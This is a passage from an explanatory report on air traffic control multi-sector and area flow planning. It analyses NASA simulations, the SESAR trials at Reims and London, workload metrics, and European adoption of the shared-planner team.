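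| Aircraft with data link | Average aircraft count | Average complexity | Average workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 22 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 17 | 21 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 18 | 20 | 2.6 |

Complexity correlated strongly with workload (0.967). Aircraft count correlated negatively with workload (−0.913), so controllers reported lower workload when they had more aircraft.

The second figure partly reflects how the traffic managers and supervisors worked. They moved aircraft out of a sector when its complexity was too high, which happened more often when few aircraft had data link. This helped create the runs with few aircraft and a lot of work. The result still shows that aircraft count can be a poor measure of workload when some aircraft take much more work than others, but the negative correlation would probably not appear in a centre that managed its traffic by aircraft count.

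The complexity measure correlated highly with workload and put the three conditions in the right order, but it greatly understated the differences between them. Workload fell by 35% between the first and last rows of the table, while complexity fell by only 9%. A planner who kept every sector at the same complexity would have given the controllers with less data link a harder job. Lee and Prevot concluded that equipment should have a greater weight.

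A simulation of airspace around Cleveland in July 2011 exposed another weakness. It had one-way lanes for traffic to and from New York, and the researchers assumed that controllers could practically ignore aircraft with data link in those lanes. As a result, the predicted complexity was much too low in a sector with two lanes. Controllers could ignore such an aircraft only if no other aircraft was trying to cross the lane and it did not have to leave the lane within the sector. About half of the aircraft met both conditions. Prevot and Lee corrected the formula, and it then matched the ratings much better, but they tested the correction on the same runs that had shown them the error.

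Toy (2015), in *Complexity Metric Comparison Study for Controller Workload Prediction*, tested the measure independently at Delft University of Technology. Participants used a different planning tool, which showed the space available for rerouting each aircraft. The measure looked promising, but only after Toy shifted the data by 800 to 1,100 seconds, or about 13 to 18 minutes. One likely reason is that people who can solve problems early do the work at a different time from the traffic peak. If so, a supervisor may not be able to tell from a red cell for 2:45 when the controller will be busiest, because the shift is about as long as one 15-minute block in the load table.

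### What the operators used

In 2009, four area flow planners rated 68 functions of the workstation from 1 to 6, and the average was 4.47. Data link to the aircraft scored highest, and trial planning, the load tables and the load graphs were also near the top. The planners were experienced supervisors and traffic managers, so their opinions are informed, but four people are too few to rank functions with similar scores.

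Usage records show that the planners and the coordinator used group trial planning 201 times, for a total of 980 aircraft. The largest group had 52 aircraft and the average was 4.9, but the most common size was two. Prevot and colleagues call it the most used method, with 34% of all trial plans, but that share counts every aircraft in a group separately. Counting each time someone started a plan, the basic route command was used far more often, at 883 times. The planners and the coordinator therefore mostly adjusted one or two flights at a time and rarely moved a whole stream.

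The planners liked the filters that picked out flights by weather or airport, scoring each 5.5. They scored a filter for finding one particular aircraft only 1.75, which makes sense because a planner starts with a crowded sector and doesn't yet know which flights to move.

The planners often used the complexity figure, usually together with the aircraft count, but seldom looked up the factors behind it. Skipping the factors saved time, and a storm is easy to see on the map without them. But a planner who skips them can more easily miss that a sector scores 28 because many aircraft are climbing, in which case stopping a climb early may help more than moving a cruising flight.

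Some problems came from the equipment. It was easy to select the wrong aircraft where several were close together, and the software that recorded the screens for the researchers slowed the displays. The most common request for the load table was to add flights that were due to take off. A flight that leaves a nearby airport in 20 minutes can be in a sector 45 minutes from now. If a sector's forecast of 21 aircraft leaves out six such departures, the planner sees a green number for what will be another overload of 27.

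### SESAR's Extended ATC Planner

DSNA, the French air navigation service provider, developed the Extended ATC Planner with its control centre at Reims. European flow managers traditionally protect a crowded sector with a regulation, which limits how many flights may enter it per hour and holds others on the ground. The SESAR Joint Undertaking says the usual procedures are too slow when traffic is both heavy and complex. The new planner tries to remove the last part of an overload without delaying a large number of flights.

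The planner's two-hour traffic display uses data from Europe's central flow management system. Other displays list the flights involved and show occupancy counts, the number of aircraft in a sector at a given moment. When the planner declares a hotspot, the warning also appears on the controllers' screens. A controller in a quiet sector can then see that a colleague is about to become busy and plan accordingly.

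The planner next looks for a short-term measure, and the software helps find suitable flights. The SESAR Joint Undertaking lists minor ground delays, small reroutes and level caps, which keep a flight below a set level. The Extended ATC Planner mainly uses measures for flights already in the air. If 44 flights are due to enter a sector in an hour and it can take only 40, the planner might cap four of them so that they pass underneath. A regulation could remove the same excess but might also delay many of the other flights.

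The proposal goes electronically to both the sector that will lose the flight and the one that will receive it. The controllers can answer when they have time and carry out the measure if they agree.

The steps are close to NASA's, but the French planner had less help in judging how difficult a sector would be. NASA's load table combined weather, climbs and traffic in one figure. The Extended ATC Planner worked with improved counts, and DSNA listed better complexity assessment among its next steps. However, the French tools showed hotspot warnings to every tactical controller, while NASA's controllers received a new route without a reason.

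### The live trial at Reims

DSNA tested the job with real traffic at Reims from 16 to 21 June 2015, according to ATC Network's *The Extended ATC Planner (EAP)*. The trial included a complete position for the planner and matching functions on the controllers' screens. Several earlier live trials had helped refine the tools and the procedure.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that flow managers could use more short-term measures and target them more accurately. As a result, they needed fewer regulations or could let more flights per hour through the ones they kept, and delays fell. Controllers found the proposals easy to carry out because the proposals did not create new conflicts.

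The controllers also reported a lower workload than with the paper method, in which someone from the flow management position brought them a request and stood waiting for an answer. An electronic message let the controller finish with a pilot first. This is a real improvement, but it comes from a better way of delivering requests and may be only weak evidence that the sectors became easier to control.

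SESAR also observed that controllers worked slightly fewer hours in total while the planner was on duty. A centre saves hours overall only if this reduction is larger than the planner's own hours.

The trial shows that the procedure can work in a busy control room, which a simulation cannot show. However, the public accounts of the trial do not report minutes of delay, workload ratings or the number of measures, so readers cannot estimate the size of the benefit. Six days in June is also a short period for measuring delays that change with the weather.

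### What stays with the tactical controllers

The tactical controllers still keep aircraft apart, which neither planner does. They talk to the pilots, resolve conflicts, hand flights over and deal with anything that changes in the last half hour. They, their own planners or their radar associates still agree the levels at which flights enter and leave the sector. If a reroute fails, the sector receives the traffic it would have had without an area flow planner, and the supervisor has to find another way to manage it.

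This is why an area flow planner can cover more sectors than a shared planner. In the 2009 simulation, two area flow planners covered seven sectors. If each sector had 20 aircraft, there would be 140 flights, and the planners might have to move only ten. A shared planner for just three of those sectors would be responsible for the entry and exit levels of every flight, up to 60 at a time.

The number of sectors is therefore a poor measure of an area flow planner's workload. One person might watch ten sectors on a clear afternoon and have almost nothing to do, while a single sector with a line of storms might need 15 reroutes, each affecting neighbouring sectors that also have problems. Adding sectors does increase the number of supervisors and other planners who must agree to a plan, even if the number of reroutes stays the same.

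An area flow planner also has more time to catch up than a shared planner. When a shared planner falls five minutes behind, other sectors wait for answers about flights that are already close. An area flow planner can usually fall five minutes behind without much harm. After a 20-minute delay, however, a flight that was 45 minutes from the crowded sector is only 25 minutes away, and the problem has passed to the supervisor.

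## NASA's 2009 and 2010 simulations of area flow planning

In 2009, NASA and the FAA tested whether a control centre needs dedicated area flow planners, or whether its existing traffic managers and supervisors can do the same planning with the same tools. In May 2010, they ran a second simulation without dedicated planners. Some aircraft had no data link, so controllers had to read new routes to their pilots by radio.

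### The 2009 comparison

The test airspace was seven high-altitude sectors on the eastern side of the Kansas City centre, each with one tactical controller. In half of the runs, a traffic management coordinator and an area supervisor did all the planning for these sectors. In the other half, four area flow planners joined them. Two covered the northern and southern parts of the test airspace, and the other two covered the western side of the Kansas City centre and the neighbouring Memphis centre.

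Four of the eight scenarios had one and a half times the normal traffic of the day, with some sectors much busier than others. The other four had normal traffic and moving thunderstorms.

Prevot and colleagues gave the coordinator and the supervisor the planning tools in every run, with or without the added planners. Any difference between the two sets of runs should therefore come from the planners rather than from the new tools.

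The researchers ran the experiment twice, in two-week sessions with different participants. Each session had ten FAA staff, including four controllers and the people who worked as planners, and retired controllers filled the remaining positions. The first session showed that the training and procedures needed changes, so Smith and colleagues reported only the second. Leaving out runs in which people were still struggling with the procedures is reasonable, but it means that all the published results come from one team. If that team's coordinator was unusually slow at building reroutes, for example, every run without planners would look worse than with a different coordinator.

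### A small drop in workload

The tactical controllers' workload ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6, averaged 2.82 with the planners and 3.09 without them from half an hour into each run until the end. The difference was statistically significant but small. Each controller gave about 15 ratings in that time, so a drop of 0.27 is equivalent to giving a rating one point lower about four times.

The controllers found their workload fairly acceptable with either team. On average, they rated its acceptability at 4.87 with the planners and 4.41 without, both in the middle of the scale.

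In the heavy-traffic runs, the planners kept slightly more aircraft out of the test sectors, which explains some of the drop in controller workload. But in sector 90, one of the busiest, the controller's workload was much lower with the planners even though the aircraft count was nearly the same with both teams. In the storm runs, the planners also hardly changed the number of aircraft in the sectors. They must have made the traffic easier to handle in some other way, perhaps by sorting out routes before the flights arrived.

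The conflict counts are consistent with this. The software predicted an average of 103 conflicts per heavy-traffic run with the planners and about 119 without them. In the storm runs, the averages were about 57 with the planners and 68 without. With only four scenarios of each kind, neither difference quite reached statistical significance.

### Fewer overloaded sectors

The planners had a larger effect on overloads. Every minute, the software predicted how many aircraft each sector would have above its limit at five future times. Smith and colleagues added up these excess aircraft for the four heavy-traffic runs, and for runs in which nobody intervened and every aircraft flew its original route.

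| Minutes ahead | Nobody intervenes | Without planners | With planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 29 | 12 |
| 45 | 92 | 63 | 47 |
| 30 | 232 | 161 | 92 |
| 15 | 308 | 116 | 48 |
| 1 | 352 | 111 | 45 |

These figures reflect both the size of each overload and how long it lasts. A sector that is two aircraft over its limit for five minutes adds ten to the total.

The rows also cover different periods. A run lasted 75 minutes, so most of the forecasts for 60 minutes ahead covered traffic after the run had ended. The forecasts for one minute ahead are the closest to what the controllers faced.

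In that row, the total falls from 352 to 111 without the planners and to 45 with them. The existing team therefore achieved 241 of the 307 reduction, or nearly four-fifths. The planners removed more than half of the remaining 111.

The first step is hard to interpret because tactical controllers worked in both sets of runs but not in the runs where nobody intervened. Some of the 241 may come from changes that controllers would have made anyway. To measure the value of the planning itself, the researchers would have needed another set of runs in which controllers worked as usual without anyone using the planning tools.

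In the row for 60 minutes ahead, the total was 35 with no intervention, 29 with the coordinator alone and 12 with the planners as well. The coordinator was responsible for problems that far ahead even when the planners were there. Smith and colleagues suggest that the coordinator could concentrate on these problems because the planners were handling the nearer ones.

The 45-minute difference was not statistically significant, but the other four were, and the results for the last half hour were very strong. The tests probably overstate the certainty, because they count each excess aircraft in each minute as a separate event. A sector that is over its limit at 2:50 is likely to still be over it at 2:51, so ten minutes of overload are much weaker evidence than ten unrelated overloads.

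### Better routes around storms

In the storm scenarios, 341 aircraft would have flown into bad weather in the test sectors if nobody had acted. The team without planners rerouted 298 of them, but 81 of those (27%) still entered bad weather. With the planners, the team rerouted 289, and 51 of those (18%) still entered it.

The larger team got this result while sending these aircraft fewer new routes, 488 compared with 525 without the planners. The next table shows who initiated the routes and how many went to aircraft that then stayed clear of the weather.

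| Who initiated the route | Without planners | Stayed clear | With planners | Stayed clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller of the stormy sector | 176 | 119 (68%) | 158 | 120 (76%) |
| Controller of an earlier sector | 220 | 165 (75%) | 165 | 130 (79%) |
| Coordinator or planner | 129 | 109 (84%) | 165 | 151 (92%) |

Routes from the coordinator or a planner worked best in both sets of runs, but the shift of work from controllers to planners explains little of the improvement. The overall success rate rose from 75% to 82%, mainly because all three groups did better. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the shift would have raised the overall rate only to 76%. Smith and colleagues think the tactical controllers built better routes because they had fewer to build and more time for each. However, some aircraft received several new routes, so a controller's later reroute may have worked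 partly because a planner had already moved the aircraft most of the way around the storm.

The simulated pilots never asked to avoid weather. Real pilots can see storms on their own radar and ask for a turn, so fewer aircraft would have entered storms with either team. A poor route would more often have led to an extra radio call when the controller was already busy. The difference between 81 and 51 is therefore better evidence of planning quality than of how many flights a centre would keep out of thunderstorms.

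The larger team with planners reduced overloads without noticeably changing the distance flown. Rerouted flights in the heavy-traffic runs flew an average of 3.9 extra nautical miles with the planners and 3.5 without. In the storm runs, they averaged 25.2 extra miles with the planners and 27.3 without, both a little over three minutes at cruising speed. Four scenarios of each kind are too few to rule out a small difference.

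### What the extra people could have done instead

Because both teams had the same tools, the comparison separates the effect of the planners from the effect of the equipment, but not the effect of the new job from the effect of having more people. Prevot and colleagues found that the supervisor used the tools to watch the traffic and did not build trial routes, so without the planners, one coordinator did nearly all the route planning for seven sectors. With the planners, three people shared that work, and two more worked on the surrounding airspace.

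In their final report on the 2010 simulation, Smith and colleagues attribute the 2009 improvement to the larger team, which could divide the work better, rather than to the new position. Three people would probably have done better than one regardless of their positions. A fairer test of the new position would compare a coordinator and two area flow planners with three coordinators who divided the same work.

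The tactical controllers in the 2009 simulation worked alone, so a centre with two spare controllers could instead have assigned them to the two busiest sectors as radar associates. Workload in those two sectors might then have fallen by more than 0.27, the average drop that the planners achieved across all seven sectors. But an associate would not have kept any aircraft out of an overloaded sector, and the simulation did not compare planners with associates.

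### More people to telephone

People in the planning positions also made more two-party calls with the area flow planners, averaging 92.1 per run compared with 34.5 without them. The average call was shorter, at 36 seconds instead of 48. Multiplying the number of calls by their average length gives roughly 55 minutes of calls per run with the planners and 28 minutes without them.

The number of people who could call each other also doubled, from four without the planners to eight with them, counting the retired staff who played the surrounding airspace's coordinator and supervisor. This raised the number of possible pairs from six to 28. Calls rose much less than the number of pairs, because most planners had no reason to speak to most of the others. But a centre that added more planners could not assume that the time each person spent on the telephone would stay the same.

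The main difficulty was the call load on the Kansas City coordinator, who was at the centre of the network and spent about 40% of each run (30 of 75 minutes) on calls. The area flow planners spent less than 22% and the supervisor less than 15%. Smith and colleagues doubted that the coordinator had enough time left for other work.

The coordinator spent about the same total time on the telephone with and without the planners. Calls to the supervisor of the test sectors fell by about half, and calls to the supervisor on the western side almost stopped, but calls to and from the planners replaced them. The planners therefore took over route planning without reducing the time the coordinator spent explaining and agreeing plans. The coordinator rated working with the supervisor at 1.4 and working with the planners at 2.8, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult).

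The supervisor also received more than twice as many calls when the planners were present, and all the additional calls came from the two local planners. The supervisor, who was responsible for watching the control room, then had to relay some of the requests to the tactical controllers.

### Why sitting apart made it worse

The researchers kept the participants apart because the 2006 simulation had suggested that a planner could work away from the rest of the team, and they wanted to examine this further. In 2009, planners, coordinators and supervisors could speak to each other only through the voice system, so they could not point at a screen while they talked. When a plan affected several people, the participants had to set up a conference call or send the routes electronically, and they often did both.

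This coordination work was visible because NASA had just installed a voice system that imitated the FAA's, with touch screens for direct and conference calls. Prevot, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Human-In-the-Loop Evaluation of NextGen Concepts in the Airspace Operations Laboratory*, admit that the laboratory had previously modelled coordination between ground staff poorly. Earlier simulations there may therefore have understated the coordination work that new planning jobs required.

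Smith and colleagues expect that seating the coordinator and all of a centre's planners in one room would greatly reduce the extra communication. This is plausible, because a planner who can see a colleague's screen doesn't need to call to ask which flights that colleague is moving. But Smith and colleagues did not test this arrangement in 2009, and the calls to supervisors and other centres would remain.

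Some of the talking was also unnecessary. Participants said that people often read out individual aircraft and routes when a general description would have been enough. If the routes are already on the other person's screen, a planner can simply say, for example, that four flights are going north around a storm. A centre could teach this habit without changing the layout of its control room.

### Where the planner should sit

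The participants disagreed about the best place for an area flow planner, because each location makes it easier to talk to different people. In the traffic management unit, the planner would sit near the coordinator and the other planners, so they could divide up problems quickly and would be less likely to reroute the same aircraft twice.

A planner in the control room would be close to the supervisor and the tactical controllers, and could see which controllers are busy and which have time to carry out a reroute. One participant suggested that the planner speak directly to the controllers, so that the supervisor would be kept informed but no longer have to pass on every message.

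Participants also thought that people would trust a planner more easily if the planner sat nearby, where they could see the planner at work. Tactical controllers received no explanation with a request, so they had to trust that the planner had a good reason for it. The supervisor had to believe that the planner was helping the sectors in that room and not just moving traffic into them for someone else's benefit.

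They also suggested rotating people between jobs and certifying planners on the local airspace. They wanted planners to have worked as controllers, so that their routes would look reasonable to the controllers issuing them, and to have traffic management experience, so that they would not protect one sector at the expense of the rest. This makes the job harder to staff than it appears from the simulation, since anyone with all these qualifications probably already works as a supervisor or traffic manager.

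### Mixed equipment in May 2010

All the aircraft in the 2009 simulation had data link, which made reroutes easy to deliver. By 2010 the researchers expected airlines to install it more slowly, so they tested whether the planning would work when many aircraft could receive instructions only by voice.

The new simulation was smaller, with one day of training and two of data collection. It covered four of the seven Kansas City sectors and had no area flow planners. Three coordinators in the traffic management unit, one of them supervisory, did most of the planning, and each pair of sectors had its own area supervisor.

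The team worked eight one-hour runs, all with storms and heavy traffic. Data link was available on 10% of the aircraft in two runs, 50% in four and 90% in two. The researchers used the same traffic twice, giving data link in the second version only to the aircraft that had lacked it in the first. Any difference between aircraft with and without data link was therefore unlikely to come from one group having easier routes.

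An aircraft without data link takes more of a controller's time because the controller has to read out the new route, listen to the pilot repeat it and enter the change in the computer. The controller also has to tell the pilot when to change frequency, which the system did automatically for aircraft with data link. To help, the researchers gave each sector a radar associate, who prepared routes for the tactical controller to read out.

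Planners could place a turn anywhere on the map for aircraft with data link. For other aircraft, the software moved the turn to the nearest named point, because a controller can't easily read a string of coordinates over the radio. These points were far apart, and some aircraft flew farther than necessary. Among flights through the test sectors whose routes became longer, those without data link flew an average of 18.8 extra miles, compared with 10.9 for those with it. Controllers often gave a flight a more direct route a few minutes later, which helped the airline but added another radio call.

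### Whether planning still worked

The team kept the traffic manageable at all three equipment levels. In the runs where half the aircraft had data link, 26 aircraft entered medium or severe weather, compared with 104 when nobody intervened. After each run, the six FAA participants rated how acceptable the operation was on a scale from 1 to 10. Of their 48 ratings, 41 were 8 or higher.

Smith and colleagues found that significantly fewer aircraft passed through each sector in the runs where 10% of aircraft had data link than in the other runs. The sector controllers' average workload fell with each increase in that share. The coordinators' and supervisors' workload was about the same at 10% and 50%, and lower at 90%.

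The ratings at low equipage levels depend on the extra staff. With 10% of aircraft equipped, up to eight controllers worked four sectors, compared with seven controllers for seven sectors in 2009. The ratings therefore don't show that a tactical controller working alone could have managed the same traffic. The planning team was also under strain at times. In one run at 10%, the person acting as supervisory coordinator rated the workload as too high because so many flights needed rerouting in the first twenty minutes.

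Controllers, supervisors and coordinators all reported the most frustration in the 50% runs, which had an even mixture of aircraft with and without data link, because they had to keep switching between two ways of working. These runs were half of the total but accounted for six of the seven cases in which a controller used the wrong command for an aircraft with data link, and for 11 of the 15 reports of confusion or duplicated work within a sector team. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a centre might find the middle of the transition to data link harder than the beginning.

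The sector teams also let aircraft get too close to each other 20 times in eight hours of simulated traffic. Smith and colleagues examined each case and found no connection with the planning or the mixture of equipment. Seventeen of the 20 involved an aircraft that was climbing or descending, and 17 occurred in the two sectors with retired controllers, which also had the most difficult traffic. This makes other causes more likely, but the simulation had no comparison runs without the planning, so it can't show whether planning made these incidents more or less frequent.

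### How often controllers accepted a planned route

The participants sent 1,595 electronic requests for new routes, nearly two-thirds of them for aircraft without data link. The people who received them carried out 1,574, or almost 99%. Most of the requests did not go to the controllers being tested, so this rate is limited evidence that tactical controllers will accept routes designed by somebody else.

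Retired controllers handling the surrounding airspace received 1,366 of the requests and refused none. They did not have to keep aircraft out of storms or resolve conflicts in their own airspace, so they had little reason to refuse. The four test sectors received the other 229. Controllers sent 166 of those, often when a radar associate sent a route to the tactical controller in the next seat.

That leaves 63 requests from coordinators or supervisors to the test sectors, about eight per run. The controllers rejected only one. This is still encouraging, but the sample is much smaller than the total suggests. The simulation also could not show how busy upstream controllers would respond to such requests.

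### Which aircraft the planners moved

The researchers told the planners to move aircraft that lacked data link before moving others. This fit a "best-equipped, best-served" policy that the FAA was considering, which would reward airlines for buying new equipment. It also helped the planners reduce the sector controllers' workload, because aircraft that need radio calls take more work to handle.

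Aircraft with data link made 1,938 crossings of the test sectors and the others made 1,688, counting a flight once for each sector it crossed. In the traffic that the researchers ran with 10% and 90% of aircraft equipped, the same set of aircraft made 975 crossings with data link and 807 without it.

The planners were following an instruction, so these figures show that they could apply the policy, but not what they would have chosen to do without it. The coordinators said they had to resist moving aircraft that had data link, because those were easier to reroute. Without a clear rule, an airline that bought the equipment might have had its flights moved more often.

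Participants agreed that planners could reasonably apply such a policy, but disagreed about whether tactical controllers should be asked to do so. A controller resolving a conflict already has to choose a safe solution quickly, and current practice is to serve flights in the order they arrive. A planner working 40 minutes ahead has more time to weigh one airline's flight against another's.

### Whether planning needs its own position

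Smith and colleagues concluded from the 2009 simulation that area flow planning was useful but might not need a new position. Sector loads were manageable with both teams, and the gains from adding planners were modest. The participants liked the tools but saw no need for a separate position. The researchers then began to treat planning as a task that several people could do and renamed it "flow-based trajectory management".

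The 2010 simulation supports them on one point, because a team without area flow planners did the planning successfully. The two people who worked in the traffic management unit had also taken part in 2009, and both said the new arrangement was better. By their account, nobody had organised the planners properly in 2009. They credited the supervisory coordinator with reducing duplicated work in 2010 by giving each of the other coordinators a clear part of the problem. They tried dividing the work by geography, by type of problem and by altitude, and found that altitude caused the least overlap.

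Some of the extra work that the new position seemed to create in 2009 may therefore have come from poor supervision. Four planners with a clear division of work and a supervisor might have needed fewer calls. The two simulations differed in too many other ways to measure this effect, including the number of sectors, the equipment on the aircraft and the presence of radar associates.

In the 2010 simulation, three traffic managers served four sectors, while in 2009 a coordinator and two local planners had served seven. The 2010 simulation dropped the title of area flow planner but used about as many people to do the work. It is good evidence that traffic managers can do this planning, but only weak evidence that a centre could add it without adding staff.

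The supervisors did not take over much of this work either. In 2010, the Kansas City coordinators sent 581 route requests and the two supervisors sent 44. One supervisor avoided the full planning station because it was in a corner, away from the controllers. The other used it and once noticed too late that a tactical controller needed help. Better placement of the screens might reduce this problem, but supervisors would still not be watching the room while they designed a reroute 40 minutes ahead.

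The strongest argument for treating planning as a task rather than a permanent position is that a centre doesn't need it all day. If storms or heavy traffic require two planners for four hours, traffic managers who step in when needed would spend eight staff-hours on planning, while two permanent positions open for 16 hours would use 32. The saving depends on the traffic management unit having enough trained people when a storm arrives, which is also when they are busiest with their other work.

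## Later SESAR trials and operational use

Only a few countries use multi-sector planners in live operations. At the end of 2024, seven of the 55 states in the European region of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) reported that they had finished introducing multi-sector planning, according to ICAO's *ASBU Implementation Monitoring Report*. Another 37 had no plans for it or thought it did not apply to them. Eurocontrol compiled the report in November 2025 to track a worldwide programme of air traffic upgrades.

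### American centres

In the United States, NASA's researchers had come to treat area flow planning as a task for existing staff instead of a new position. The FAA's traffic flow software now includes a function, Airborne Reroute, that fits this view. A traffic manager designs new routes for specific airborne flights, and the software sends the routes to the tactical controllers handling those flights.

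This puts part of the area flow planner's job in the traffic management unit. Electronic delivery of reroutes is useful with or without a dedicated planner, so this doesn't show that the FAA was following NASA's advice. A centre may still have tried a dedicated planner at some point.

### A trial closer to the airports

In Europe, SESAR 2020 continued the work on shared planners in PJ.10-01a, "High Productivity Controller Team Organisation". CORDIS's *Separation Management En-Route and TMA* describes the aim as new sector teams and supporting tools that would improve flight profiles, reduce delays and lower providers' costs. One planner would support several tactical controllers, with coordinated boundaries. According to the eATM Portal, the planner should also help manage the tactical controllers' workload, so that a critical traffic situation is manageable by the time it reaches them.

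The first trial took place in November 2018 in extended terminal airspace, where flights begin descending towards busy airports or finish climbing away from them. This airspace is demanding for a shared planner because many flights are changing level and arrivals from several directions must merge, although standing agreements often cover much of the traffic.

According to the CORDIS summary, the controllers who took part showed "positive interest", and the team structure could lower costs. The project found "no major blocking point" to introducing the structure in complex terminal airspace in the coming years. The summary does not include the number of controllers, traffic levels, workload ratings or productivity figures.

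Finding no obstacle to further work does not show that a planner can keep up during the busiest hour.

The project scheduled a second trial for May 2019 and planned a similar validation in en route airspace. The Italian provider, ENAV, postponed its own exercise. The project revised its scope to reflect the "actual status" of multi-sector planning operations, perhaps because some providers were already using shared planners.

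The project later raised its target from V2 to V3. For PJ.10-01a, CORDIS lists three V3 documents, covering operational requirements, a technical specification and a cost-benefit analysis, but no validation report. It does list a validation report for PJ.10-05, another part of the same project.

### Moving the boundary between tactical controllers

The second wave of SESAR 2020 proposed another way to even out the tactical controllers' work. In CORDIS's *PJ.10 W2 Separation Management and Controller Tools*, the planner can move the internal boundary, which shifts whole flights from one controller to the other. The planner in the London trial could change the level at which a flight crossed that boundary, which shifts a climb between the controllers but leaves each with the same aircraft.

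For example, the west controller might have 14 aircraft and the east controller 10, with 48 flights an hour crossing the boundary between them. A jet at 480 knots covers 20 nautical miles in two and a half minutes, so on average two of these aircraft are within 20 miles of the boundary on the west side. If the planner moves the boundary 20 miles west, each controller has 12.

The project description does not cover the handover, but most of it follows from the ordinary rules of control. The east controller becomes responsible for keeping aircraft apart in the 20-mile strip and so needs to talk to the pilots there. Eastbound flights in the strip were about to change to the east frequency anyway and can do so early. Westbound flights are more awkward, because their pilots have only just changed to the west frequency and would have to go back to the east controller for a minute or two before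 changing again.

The simplest solution is to leave the westbound flights with the west controller until they are out of the strip. Both controllers then have aircraft in the same airspace for up to two and a half minutes, and each needs to see the instructions the other has given pilots. The east controller also needs to know what the west controller has agreed by radio but not entered in the system, such as a heading around a storm or a promise of a lower level.

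The move also disrupts plans for flights that have not reached the boundary. An eastbound flight now leaves the west sector two and a half minutes sooner. If it needed that time to finish a climb at 1,000 feet a minute, it will cross the new boundary 2,500 feet below its agreed level. The planner therefore has to recheck the flights due to cross soon. At 48 flights an hour, 12 will cross in the next 15 minutes, and checking them at 30 seconds each takes six minutes.

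That time is worth taking if the west sector will be busier for the next hour, but probably not if the imbalance will last only ten minutes. The planner also has to act before the west controller is overloaded, because telling pilots to change frequency takes radio time.

Predefined boundaries would make the change easier because controllers could practise with each layout and the centre could write standing agreements for it. ICAO describes similar software, called dynamic sectorisation, which compares the traffic forecast with a set of prepared sector layouts and proposes the best one. By the end of 2024, 36 states had this software, which lets them adjust sectors to the traffic without opening more positions, whether or not they have a shared planner.

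The final report of the second-wave project describes no exercise in which a planner moved the boundary, so this part of the job is still a proposal.

### What ATC18 asks of a control centre

ATC18 is the European implementation objective for the 1P-2T team. The eATM Portal's *ATC18 — Multi-Sector Planning En-route* divides it into four tasks for the provider: adapt the control system, write procedures, train the controllers and carry out a safety assessment where necessary.

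The control system has to let one planner position work with two adjacent tactical positions. If the software is set up with a separate planner for each sector, it will send offers from neighbouring sectors to two places. The centre needs to change this so that both sets of offers reach the shared planner and a supervisor can switch between teams of two, three and four people during a shift. The objective therefore requires flexible allocation of roles and airspace.

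The procedures must cover the new division of work, including what happens when both tactical controllers need the planner at once. Training has to cover teamwork as well as the tools. Planners used to working one sector need to practise dividing their attention between two, and tactical controllers need to practise working with a planner who may be busy helping the other controller.

The eATM Portal's *HUM-006 — New staffing configuration/ Multi Sector Planner in TMA/eTMA* describes the same change in terminal airspace and adds two requirements. The provider has to review the planner's licence conditions, and the workplace layout has to suit the new pattern of communication. For example, if the two tactical controllers normally sit at opposite ends of a row, the centre may need to move them so that both can speak to the planner.

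The expected benefits of ATC18 are fairly small. According to the eATM Portal, the lower workload might bring "marginal capacity gains", and direct routes should increase slightly because a shortcut across two adjacent sectors needs approval from one shared planner instead of two. The page also lists cost efficiency as a benefit but gives no figure.

The objective is local, so each provider decides whether it needs the team, and none of the published dates is binding. Another eATM Portal page lists the end of 2016 for first operational use and the end of 2020 for full use. The ATC18 page lists a later date for full use, the end of 2024, as guidance only, and a date of January 2030 for compiling statistics.

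### Which countries have introduced it

By the time of the eATM Portal's *ATM Master Plan Level 3 Implementation Report 2022*, providers in Israel, Italy, Norway, Poland, Romania and Sweden had introduced multi-sector planning. Ireland was halfway through introducing it. Switzerland, Spain, Finland, Greece, North Macedonia and Moldova had plans to introduce it, with completion dates between 2021 and 2030.

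The forecast was that 13 states would have the team by 2030, including the six that already had it. Even adding only seven in eight years may have been optimistic, since the situation had hardly changed since 2019.

NATS ran the London trial, but Britain was not among the states that had introduced the team or planned to. France, whose provider was also a partner in the first SESAR project, is outside the area the portal lists for ATC18. Of the three partner countries, only Spain had a plan. Successful research in a country was evidently not enough for the team to be introduced there.

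ICAO recorded no new completions during 2024. Three states expected to finish by the end of 2026. Of the eight others that had plans but had not finished, most had later dates.

ICAO's report lists seven states, up from six in the 2022 report, but ICAO's European region covers more countries, so the increase does not show progress. Two of the seven, Russia and Tajikistan, are outside Eurocontrol's reporting system, which leaves five inside it, one fewer than in 2022. A provider may have stopped using the team, or a state may have changed how it answers the question.

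The cases of Russia and Tajikistan also raise doubts about what states mean by reporting completion. At the end of 2024, neither country had finished introducing basic conflict detection and conformance monitoring, which warns when an aircraft departs from its planned path. Tajikistan expected to finish in 2025 and Russia in 2026. ICAO counts this upgrade as complete only when both functions are in place, so either country may already have had one of them. But their planners probably did not have the same support as the planner in London.

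A report of completion is also weak evidence of daily use, because a provider can have the software, procedures and trained staff for a 1P-2T team while its supervisors seldom set one up. Neither monitoring report names a control centre that uses such teams every day or gives the number of hours that shared planners work.

### Reasons the states give

Most of the 37 states without plans told ICAO this was because of their existing control systems, the layout of their airspace or a lack of perceived benefit over current operations. ICAO does not count how many gave each reason, which matters because a new control system could remove the first obstacle but would not help a state with no suitable pair of sectors.

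ICAO also notes that plans to introduce the team depend on major upgrades of control systems. Changing how software assigns sectors to people is expensive and affects the whole control room, so a provider that has just installed a new system may wait years for the next upgrade, even if it likes the idea.

ICAO says that a shared planner might reduce coordination work within and between centres, but that the resulting gain in capacity could vary considerably from sector to sector. Such variation is likely because sectors differ in how many flights they share and in their standing agreements.

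### Other likely reasons

A lack of conflict tools probably does not explain most of the slow adoption. By the end of 2024, 22 states had the enhanced tools, which include a "what-if" function for planners and filter out the less probable conflicts. Russia and Tajikistan were not among them, so at most five of the 22 also had multi-sector planning. At least 17 states therefore had roughly the kind of planning tools that the London team needed but had not introduced multi-sector planning.

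A more likely explanation is that no law requires providers to adopt ATC18. ICAO says dynamic sectorisation spread to 36 states mainly because a European Union regulation required it. A provider with a limited number of engineers will assign them to compulsory work first, and may never get to an optional change that is expected to increase capacity only marginally.

Training can also use up much of the early saving. Giving 60 controllers five eight-hour days of training each takes 2,400 controller-hours. A shared planner who saves three controller-hours a day saves 1,095 a year, so a centre would need more than two years to recover the training time alone. If traffic suits the team on only half the days, it would need more than four years. With four suitable pairs of sectors in use every day and the same 60 controllers, it would need about seven months.

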